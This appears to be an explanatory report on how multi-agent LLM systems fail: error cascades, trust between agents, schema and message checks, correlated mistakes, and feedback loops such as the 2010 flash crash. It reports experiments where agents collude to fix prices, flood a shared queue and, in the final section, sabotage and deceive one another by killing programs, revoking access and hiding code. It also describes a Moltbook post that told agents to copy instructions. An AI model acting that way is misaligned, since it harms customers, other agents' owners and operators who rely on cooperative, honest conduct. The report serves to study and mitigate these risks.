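The case-and-unit error would probably count as a failure to ask for clarification. Such failures, together with ignored input and withheld information, make up only 9.5% of the total. However, each of these teams had a single designer who chose its members and assigned their roles. Agents from different firms lack that common preparation, so misunderstandings may well account for a larger share of their failures. The percentages are also shares of the failures that occurred, so a firm cannot use them to estimate how likely a run is to fail.

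*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives somewhat different shares for the three groups (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%). These figures come from an earlier version of the same study, with about 200 traces, and the order of the groups is the same.

There is little replication with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, but the overall shares it reports are the same as those of Cemri and colleagues, so they hardly count as a second measurement. Its comparison of failed and successful runs is more informative. Incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checking is thus associated with failure in all three models, but a system can often make this mistake and still finish the task correctly.

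Labels from language models also need some caution. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models labeled the causes of failure using the same outputs, correct answers and definitions, but their labels differed in the details.

### Whom do agents believe?

An agent that receives a claim it cannot check must decide how much to trust the sender. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that test this decision from opposite sides.

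In one experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, simple scripts that covered overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could in principle find out, because the lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

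Anthropic compared its Claude models with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, including the lies. The other dropped the lying scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts exposed it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the first policy's performance and the second's. In the routing task, Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, kept making the correct decision about 85% of the time as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

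In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to every member favored the worse option, but individual members also had facts of their own, and all the facts together showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often a majority chose the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. As a baseline, a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

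If a majority means at least three votes out of four, members who tossed coins would have chosen the better option 31% of the time. Most of the models did about that well or worse, although their group had all the information it needed.

One might hope to protect agents from liars by making them more suspicious, but this would make the hidden-fact problem worse. Suppose the shared facts make option A four times as likely as option B to be the better one. A member then reports a fact that is certain to hold if B is better and has a 5% chance of holding if A is better. Let t be the probability that the member is honest, and suppose a dishonest member would report the fact in any case. The report then multiplies the odds in favor of B by

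1 / (1 − 0.95t).

The listener should switch to B only if this factor exceeds 4, which requires t to be above about 0.79. A listener with t = 0.9 switches, while one with t = 0.7 stays with A. The lower value helps if the member made the fact up, but leads the group to the wrong choice if the fact is true. Suspicion may not be the only problem, because a member may never mention its fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a related case, in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

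An agent can do better on both tasks only if it adjusts its trust to the source and the evidence. Mythos 5 had the best results in both experiments, so doing well on one task does not rule out doing well on the other. But the liar in the scout experiment could be detected because the scouts had overlapping views. In the hidden-fact groups, only one member had the decisive fact, so the others could not confirm it by comparing reports. The purchase is more like the hidden-fact task, since only the supplier's agent knows that the product comes in cases of 24. Anthropic notes that people handle such situations partly through reputations and courts, while agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. All the listeners and group members in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models, so the scores may not carry over to groups that include other models.

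### What structured messages catch

The usual remedy for misunderstandings is to replace free text with named fields that software can check against a schema, a list of the required fields and their allowed values. An order schema could require a unit and allow only "bottle" or "case", so the software would reject an order without a unit. But if the buyer's agent wrongly fills in "case" because that word appears on the supplier's web page, the order passes the check and is still wrong.

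The gap between valid and correct output can be large. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, to extract records from made-up invoices and complaints. The schema rejected 606 of 1,800 attempts, but 642 of the 1,194 records that passed still scored below the threshold for correct content. A single wrong field could put a record below that threshold, and people had not yet confirmed the automatic scores. The attempts also covered only 100 different documents. The gap depended heavily on the task. When the model wrote summaries, only nine of 737 valid outputs fell below the threshold.

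Chen and colleagues compared forms of handoff more directly. One agent read a request and passed its requirements to two others, which proposed settings, and a fourth agent combined the proposals into a decision. The 48 requests were artificial and included distractions, such as a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. The first agent wrote its handoff as free text, as JSON (a standard format for named fields), or as a "manifest" that quoted each requirement word for word and restated it as a condition that code could test. If a decision failed the test, the system allowed one repair and refused to commit the decision if it failed again. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small model, in runs without an attacker.

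| Form of handoff | Correct decision | Decision that broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, with a language model as checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Signed manifest, with code as checker | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| The same, with a manifest known to be correct | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

JSON alone made little difference. Decisions broke a requirement in 27 runs with JSON and 30 with free text, a gap that could easily be chance. The manifests prevented many bad decisions, but mostly through refusals to decide, and they led to no more correct decisions than plain JSON. When the researchers supplied a correct manifest, no decision broke a requirement. The remaining violations therefore came from the first agent's reading of the request, which the code could not check.

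Even this benefit depends on the model. With the larger GPT-OSS-20B, violations occurred in one of 36 runs with plain JSON and in four with signed manifests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, but it gives a firm with a better model little reason to expect manifests to reduce violations when nobody is tampering with the messages.

Correct fields can also add up to a wrong result. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel plan with a budget of $3,000. One record lists lodging for $2,880 and another lists transport for $720. Each is valid, but together they exceed the budget by $600, and checking either record alone cannot reveal this. The paper's system derives such joint requirements from the user's request and tests them while the agents work. In 9,000 tasks, it detected about 79% of failures, and about 88% of its alarms were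 correct. It also raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 58% to 85%. But it needs the user's request and the application's source code, and four firms in a purchase would probably not share these with each other.

Firms can catch some wrong values without sharing code by stating the same fact in more than one way in their messages. For example, the supplier's confirmation could be required to give the number of cases, the bottles per case and the total number of bottles. If the supplier's agent read an order for 1,200 bottles as 1,200 cases, it would report 1,200 × 24 = 28,800, and the buyer's software could reject the total. A contract that fixed the unit would prevent this mistake if both firms adopted it. Neither measure helps if the buyer's agent misreads its own firm's request for 1,200 bottles and orders 12,000. The supplier would confirm 500 × 24 = 12,000, and every field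 would agree, but the order would be ten times too large.

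## When does an error die out, and when does it spread?

Suppose a task passes through ten agents and each does its step correctly 98% of the time. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the task succeeds with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. With 100 agents, the probability falls to about 13%. Patel and colleagues use the same formula to argue that better models alone cannot make long tasks reliable, since even 99% accuracy per step gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps.

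### Repair and harm in a chain

The formula is too pessimistic if later agents repair earlier mistakes. Let p be the chance that an agent spoils a correct result and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If the chain starts from correct material, the chance that the result is wrong after n steps is

p/(p + r) · (1 − (1 − p − r)^n).

With p = 2% and r = 10%, the result is right 88% of the time after ten steps and 83% of the time after 100. The error rate levels off at p/(p + r), here one in six, whereas without repair it climbs towards 100%. In a long chain, a modest chance of repair therefore helps more than halving p, which without repair would raise success over 100 steps only to 37%.

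Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of three agents on multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and standardised exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Every question had a known answer, so Barrak could record at each stage whether an agent had corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed.

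On the exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 40% of the time as planner. When Claude and then Gemini followed it, the final answer was wrong only 9% of the time, so on balance they repaired roughly three-quarters of its errors. When two more copies of GPT-4o followed it, the final answer was wrong 23% of the time, so they repaired fewer than half. Barrak's reported repair rates, between 1% and 10%, look much lower, probably because they are shares of all answers, including those that needed no repair.

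Later agents could also lower accuracy sharply. On the programming questions, Gemini alone was right 99% of the time. When Claude and then GPT-4o revised its answers in a simple chain, accuracy fell to 72%, close to the 69% GPT-4o scored alone. A structured handoff, which validated each agent's answer and passed it to the next in a fixed format, brought accuracy back to 99%.

Barrak's results are mixed, though the paper concludes that simple chains perform worse than a competent single model. Three copies of GPT-4o in a simple chain beat GPT-4o alone on all three sets of questions, by 4 to 14 percentage points. A simple chain seems to do harm mainly when a weaker agent comes last. A pipeline's designer can put the strongest agent last, but nobody chooses the order in an ad hoc ensemble.

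### Errors that branch

An agent's output often has several readers. Suppose a wrong message has k readers, and each accepts the error and passes it on with probability a. One mistake then leads to R = k · a further mistakes on average, these lead to R² more, and so on. R plays the same part here as the reproduction number of a disease. If it is below 1, the expected number of affected agents, including the first, is

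1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

With three readers per message, the result is very sensitive to a:

| Chance that a reader accepts the error and passes it on | R | Expected number of affected agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | No limit |

Individual errors vary widely around these averages. At 0.30, all three readers reject the error 34% of the time and it stops there, so the average of 10 comes largely from a minority of long cascades. At 0.35, about 86% of errors still die out by chance, while the rest keep spreading as long as there are new agents to reach. A tester who planted five errors in such a group would see all five die out almost half the time, and might wrongly conclude that the group was safe.

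The model assumes that every message has the same number of readers, that readers decide independently, and that no agent recovers once it has accepted the error. It also assumes an endless supply of agents that have not yet seen the error. In the four-firm purchase, a cascade can affect at most four agents, whatever R is. But an agent that receives the same wrong figure from two others may be more likely to believe it.

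An agent's developer can estimate how often it accepts an error, at least for the kinds of error tested, but the number of agents that read each message depends on the ensemble. If a is 0.30, adding a fourth reader for each message raises R from 0.9 to 1.2, even though each agent is still just as likely to accept an error.

### How the shape of the group matters

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace the endless supply of readers with a fixed group and let agents recover. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a certain false claim in round t. Their equation is

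s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β · s_j(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one such agent, if it holds the claim, persuades agent i in a given round. δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, whether through forgetting, self-correction or outside checks. An agent that reads several others can pick up the claim from any of them.

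While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if β · ρ(A) > δ. A is a table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which these connections can multiply a small disturbance each round. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all read one another, but 2 for a manager and four workers who exchange messages only with the manager. With the same δ, the claim starts to spread in the fully connected group at half the β.

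This criterion can be badly misleading for a one-way chain. The spectral radius of such a chain is zero, so the criterion never predicts growth, but an error can still travel to the end of the chain without multiplying. When Xie and colleagues ran a chain of five agents, their test message ended up in the output of 92% of the agents on average.

To fit the equation, Xie and colleagues gave one agent in each group of five a random code word and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. The fitted curves were close to the observed ones, but each fit used two adjustable parameters and only four data points. Repeating a code word is also different from believing a false claim. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 in the fully connected group to 0.92 in the chain, so a value measured in one arrangement may not hold in another. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and do not offer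 it as a calibrated predictor.

A more realistic test used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The notice was placed in the instructions of the first or central agent in six popular frameworks, with three or four agents each. By the end, every agent in five of the frameworks had adopted the claim, as had 89% of agents in the sixth. Some groups included a reviewing agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread. The claim advanced one agent at a time in the chains, but reached everyone within three steps in groups that shared one conversation.

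These rates are probably close to a worst case, because an agent has good reason to treat its own instructions as true. When the researchers inserted a false claim plainly into a message, it rarely affected the final result, although in one setting it did so in 47% of runs. When they made the claim look credible in its context, it did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on the claim as well as on the agents. An unintentional error comes from the usual sender in the usual form, so its effect may be closer to that of a credible claim than a plainly inserted one, but the experiments did not test this.

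How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a manager and several workers, an error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker had average infection rates of only 9.7% and 15.9%. If β were the same for every link, then under the equation the manager would pick up the worker's error within a few rounds and pass it to everyone. Since the rates stayed low, the managers probably accepted much less from workers than workers accepted from them.

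Xie and colleagues also found that later interventions left more work to undo. An intervention at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at step 6 after 3.9 rounds. These figures measure only the amount of contaminated material, so they do not show that agents became harder to persuade, although Xie and colleagues describe the result as growing resistance to correction.

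### Can a check on messages stop the spread?

The mitigation in *From Spark to Fire* is software that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the software returns the message to the agent that sent it, with the evidence. It marks other new claims as unverified or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on how strict a mode the operator chooses.

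In the fastest mode, the final result stayed free of the planted claim in 89% of runs on average. This average includes the plainly inserted claims, which seldom spread far anyway. With a credible claim in LangGraph, one of the manager-and-worker frameworks, it stayed free in only 58% of runs. The strictest mode raised the overall average to 94% but used about 2.7 times as much text processing per successful task. By comparison, asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the claim out in 32% of runs.

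Detecting an error did little good unless the software could also stop it. When the researchers left detection on but turned off blocking and correction, only 3% of runs stayed free of the claim, compared with 2% with no mitigation.

Judging by the fitted parameters, the mitigation slowed the spread but did not make the error die out. In LangGraph, the fastest mode reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so β · ρ(A) was still above it, and by the researchers' equation the claim would have kept spreading in a longer conversation. The mitigation also needs somebody who can read and hold back every message, and the four firms in the purchase have nobody who can do this.

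A central coordinator can do some of this filtering. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, structure and task, with roughly equal computing budgets. They report that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

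The figure of 17.2 for the independent teams is an estimate, based on the amount of text in the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. These teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Their agents never communicated, so errors did not spread from one to another. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so the 17.2 is better evidence of what happens when nobody checks the work than of errors spreading.

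The effect of a team also depended greatly on the task. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, success fell from 57% to 28% with a coordinator and to 17% with independent agents. Kim and colleagues explain that agents could research different parts of a financial question at the same time, whereas each step of the planning task depended on the one before. Dividing the planning task mostly created messages and duplicated work. In an ad hoc ensemble, a structure that limits errors in one job may therefore add to them in another.

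### Spread among agents with different owners

Researchers assembled the agent teams in all these experiments. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that many different people run, is closer to an ad hoc ensemble. It keeps a public record of what the agents wrote, so researchers have been able to look for spread there.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) traces one deliberate attempt to spread a message among agents. An agent posted an invitation that asked others to write in a particular forum, save the rule in memory and copy the full invitation into all their future posts. A cluster of seven bots, which posted at equal rates, produced the great majority of the forum's posts. A few other agents followed the instructions, but there was no evidence that the invitation spread further from them. In the branching model, R was apparently well below 1 for this message. But the invitation was long and conspicuous,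 and a wrong price that looks ordinary might spread further.

Studies of mood on Moltbook had similar results. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts attracted many more replies than others, but most of these replies were neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to withdraw. These findings are weak evidence about factual errors, because an agent can reply calmly to a post and still believe a false statement in it.

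Copying is also difficult to tell from coincidence. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) defines a cascade as a set of posts from at least two agents that share a phrase of at least two words, and treats the earliest post as the source. But two agents may use the same phrase because they run on the same model, even if neither has read the other's post. The study also tests whether agents become more likely to adopt a phrase after more exposure to it. This is better evidence of copying, though a popular topic could increase both exposure and adoption.

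None of these four studies measured how often a false claim from one owner's agent became an error in another's, so R is unknown for ordinary mistakes between independently owned agents.

### Does cross-checking help?

If several agents check the same claim and the majority decides, independent mistakes largely cancel out. Suppose five checkers are each wrong 10% of the time. The probability that at least three are wrong is

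10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The result is much worse if the checkers share a weakness. Suppose 30% of each checker's errors come from a cause that affects all five at once. In 3% of cases, all five are then wrong together. In the remaining 97%, each must be wrong about 7.2% of the time to keep its overall error rate at 10%, and the majority is wrong in about 0.3% of those cases. Overall, the majority is wrong in about 3.3% of cases. Adding more checkers with the same weakness cannot bring this below 3%.

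In a common-cause failure, several agents fail together because they share a model, a data source or a weakness. The error does not need to pass between them in messages, so blocking messages would not prevent it. The failure can still look like a cascade in the records, because many agents make the same mistake at about the same time.

*The Six Sigma Agent*, by Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr, argues for voting. Their system divides a task into small actions and gives each action to five agents running on models from different companies. Software groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If that group is too small, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions from models that were each wrong 5% of the time.

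Their own treatment of shared errors makes this figure hard to accept. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two agents, they put the majority's error rate at no more than

(1 − ρ) · P + ρ · p,

where p is one agent's error rate and P the majority's error rate with independent mistakes. They measured a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. For 13 agents and p = 5%, P is about one in a million, but the second term alone is 0.08 · 0.05 = 0.4%. The bound therefore allows about 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the formula cannot support the claim of 3.4.

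Patel and colleagues also say that their target could be met even with a correlation of 0.99. This seems to be an algebra error, because solving the bound correctly for 13 agents gives about 0.00005. A weaker form of their argument for consensus still holds, since reducing errors from 5% to 0.4% would still be a twelvefold improvement, and using different models helps. The measured correlation was 0.42 with copies of one model, or 0.18 if the copies used different amounts of randomness.

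### How often do models make the same mistake?

Patel and colleagues assume that models which get something wrong usually give different wrong answers, so that no wrong answer wins the vote. Evidence from multiple-choice tests casts doubt on this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Choosing the best model requires knowing which one it is, however, and a vote may still beat a model picked at random.

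Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong, especially when the models were more accurate. Some of this agreement had an obvious cause, such as one model being built on another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A firm that picks checkers from different companies may therefore get less independence than it expects.

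In an older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had guessed among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong answer.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they often include a wrong option meant to look attractive, and models that write freely have more ways to differ. But agents can also converge when they have almost unlimited choice. Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds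 of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

A shared name is not an error, but it shows how similar agents can be when they have the same model and a similar starting point. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

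### When checkers influence one another

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish "monoculture collapse" from "conformity bias". In a monoculture, agents built on similar models have the same vulnerabilities. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. This can produce a false consensus, in which a claim looks well supported because the agents agree, although only one of them assessed it.

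Suppose again that five checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, but now the first announces its verdict, and each of the other four copies it half the time and otherwise makes its own judgement. Each checker is still wrong 10% of the time, so testing them one by one would reveal no change. But the majority is now wrong 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% when they judge independently, so most of the benefit of having five checkers is lost. A firm can avoid this by collecting all the verdicts before any checker sees another's, but it cannot easily enforce this on agents that belong to others.

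Shared weaknesses can also make a system look safer in the branching model than it is. Suppose each message has three readers that all run on the same model, and one error in ten falls in that model's blind spot. Each reader accepts a blind-spot error with probability 0.9 and any other error with probability 0.2. The average chance of acceptance is 0.27, so R appears to be a safe 0.81. For errors in the blind spot, however, R is 2.7, and such an error will almost certainly spread.

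A check that does not rely on a language model's reading is less likely to miss the same errors. In the purchase, the carrier's software could compare the shipment's weight with the weights of the buyer's past deliveries, and an order for 1,200 cases instead of 50 would stand out. The comparison would still fail if the stored weights were wrong, but that is a different weakness from the one that led the supplier's agent to misread the order.

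## How can agents fail together when no message is wrong?

A group of agents can fail even if every message is true and understood, and every agent does what its owner asked. The failure then comes from how the agents' actions affect one another. Their owners may want incompatible things, or the agents may together demand more of a shared resource than it can supply. The agents may also form a feedback loop, in which an agent's output returns as its own input through other agents or a shared resource.

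### A book for $23 million

In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes watching the prices rise and working out the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Both sellers evidently used pricing programs, which were far simpler than today's agents but had different owners and had not been tested together.

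Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath. If the other seller's price had been fixed, either program would have changed its own price once and stopped.

Let b be bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Profnath moves to 0.9983 · b, and bordeebook then moves to

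1.270589 · 0.9983 · b ≈ 1.2684 · b.

The price therefore grows by about 27% a round, and after n rounds it is 1.2684^n · b. It doubles roughly every three days.

The figures in Eisen's account fit these rules closely. On the first day profnath's copy cost $1,730,045.91, and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price as $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times as much. Under the rules, bordeebook's price should then have risen to $2,788,233 and profnath's to $2,783,493. Eisen found both prices near $2.8 million the next day, less than $5,000 apart. Bordeebook's next price should have been $3,536,675, and he recorded $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds from the first day give about $23.70 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Eisen makes one minor error, putting the first two prices $400,000 apart when the gap was about $468,000.

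On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. The loop remained, and Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19 on 23 April. The old rules would have produced prices of about $217 and then $275, not $237.19, so one of the sellers may have changed its rule or timing. At the old rate, the price would have taken about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to $23.7 million.

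### When is a loop stable?

The sellers' loop has a gain of 1.2684, the factor by which a change in price has grown when it returns to the seller that made it. A loop is stable if its gain lies between −1 and 1, because each trip around it then shrinks the disturbance. If each round also adds a fixed amount c, such as a handling fee, the price follows

b(t + 1) = g · b(t) + c,

and with a gain g below 1 it settles at c/(1 − g). In a longer loop, the gain is the product of all the agents' responses. When several loops cross, the condition is that the spectral radius of the table of responses stays below 1, as in the equation that Xie and colleagues used for false claims. If the rules are not simple multiples, the same test applies to small changes around a steady state.

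A seller cannot apply the test to its own program alone, because the gain depends on both programs' factors. Bordeebook's markup would have been harmless if profnath had undercut it by more than about 21%, since 1/1.270589 is 0.787. Neither owner knew the other's factor.

Even the number of agents can decide whether a loop is stable. Suppose several firms keep stock in a shared warehouse, and each firm's agent reads the same accurate shortage G and orders half of it. If there is a surplus, each agent sends back half. With N agents, the imbalance after one round is

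(1 − N/2) · G.

One agent alone halves the shortage each round. With three agents, the shortage becomes a surplus half as large, then a still smaller shortage, and so on until the stock is right. With five, the imbalance switches between shortage and surplus and grows by half each round, so a shortage of 100 cases becomes a surplus of 150, then a shortage of 225. This happens even though every agent follows the same rule as before and reads the stock correctly.

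A feedback loop between agents can be stable and still produce a bad outcome. In an experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same goods, bought them at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Their owners might be content with this, but customers could reasonably expect the sellers to compete.

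Feedback loops can also slowly degrade information. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes how the quality of information falls across a whole system when agents adapt to or train on one another's outputs. The article reports on a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany. The study illustrates its patterns with constructed scenarios, such as a power grid with agents at every level from the household up, so it is better evidence that such loops are possible than that they are common.

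### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of automated programs with different owners happened in a financial market. On May 6, 2010, US share indices fell 9%, a loss of more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* The staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its chronology at length in *The Flash Crash*.

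The chronology begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The market was already nervous. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect shares it held. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell at a target of 9% of the contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

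High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, at first bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. After about ten minutes the high-frequency traders began to sell too, and trading volume rose. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls this a "negative feedback loop", although engineers would call it positive because the response reinforced the change that caused it.

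Much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The volume figure that the fund's program read was accurate, but it was a poor measure of how many contracts anybody wanted to keep.

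A simplified model shows how this could escape notice in a test. Let B be the volume from unrelated trading, and let m be the number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. The volume V then follows

V(t + 1) = B + 0.09 · m · V(t).

If nobody resells the contracts, m is 1 and the program raises volume by about 10%. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles at 1.8 times B, and if each changes hands ten times, it settles at 10 times B. Once m passes 1/0.09, or about 11, volume keeps growing until buyers run out. The real m would have varied from second to second, and the owner of the selling program could not have controlled it because it depended on other firms' programs.

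By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price. Some shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

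Later research has questioned parts of this account. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account's E-mini trades on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The combined net holdings of all the short-term traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. These findings support the view that the programs ran as usual in a situation that their usual behaviour could not handle. But they do not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of it on an early version of the same paper.

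Sources also disagree about the fund's role. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the market-data company Nanex, which claimed that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, and a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of its orders were of this kind. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the futures regulator, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and scarce buyers. In 2015, the US Department of Justice accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of placing large sell orders in E-minis that he meant to cancel. If such orders helped start the crash, some of that day's messages were misleading, and the crash is a weaker example of failure without false information. In either case, the rule that tied the fund's selling to volume was risky.

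### Too many requests

The fund's program harmed others by using up the available buyers. Agents can use up a computer system's capacity in the same way. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

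When free places go to whoever asks next, an agent can gain by asking more often. If there are many agents and the others do not react, an agent that doubles its request rate nearly doubles its share. If every agent doubles its rate, the shares stay the same and the system has twice as many requests to handle.

The extra requests can also reduce the useful work the system does. Suppose 20 agents each send 30 requests a second, and the system needs a millisecond to refuse each one. Refusals then take up 60% of its time. At 50 requests a second from each agent, the system would spend all its time on refusals and accept nothing. Every request is honest, and a test with a single agent sending 30 requests a second would have used 3% of the system's time.

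Anthropic does not give the system's capacity, so readers cannot tell from the 117 accepted jobs how many others the flood prevented. It picked out one run and reports no average. It attributes this kind of failure partly to the similarity of agents that run on the same model. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does so. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

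Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules for a scarce resource, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Agents that meet at run time would also have to find the forum, and a newcomer that hadn't read the rules could flood the queue again.

### Instructions that cannot all be carried out

The agents in the queue could have completed their tasks one after another, but Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks contradicted each other. The researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. Each had its own machine and extensive rights on the shared server, and the researchers observed them over four hours. They ran 120 episodes per model.

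All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They stopped one another's programs, revoked one another's access and disguised their own code. The conflict began without any false message, since each agent was following its own genuine instructions, but the agents then started to deceive one another.

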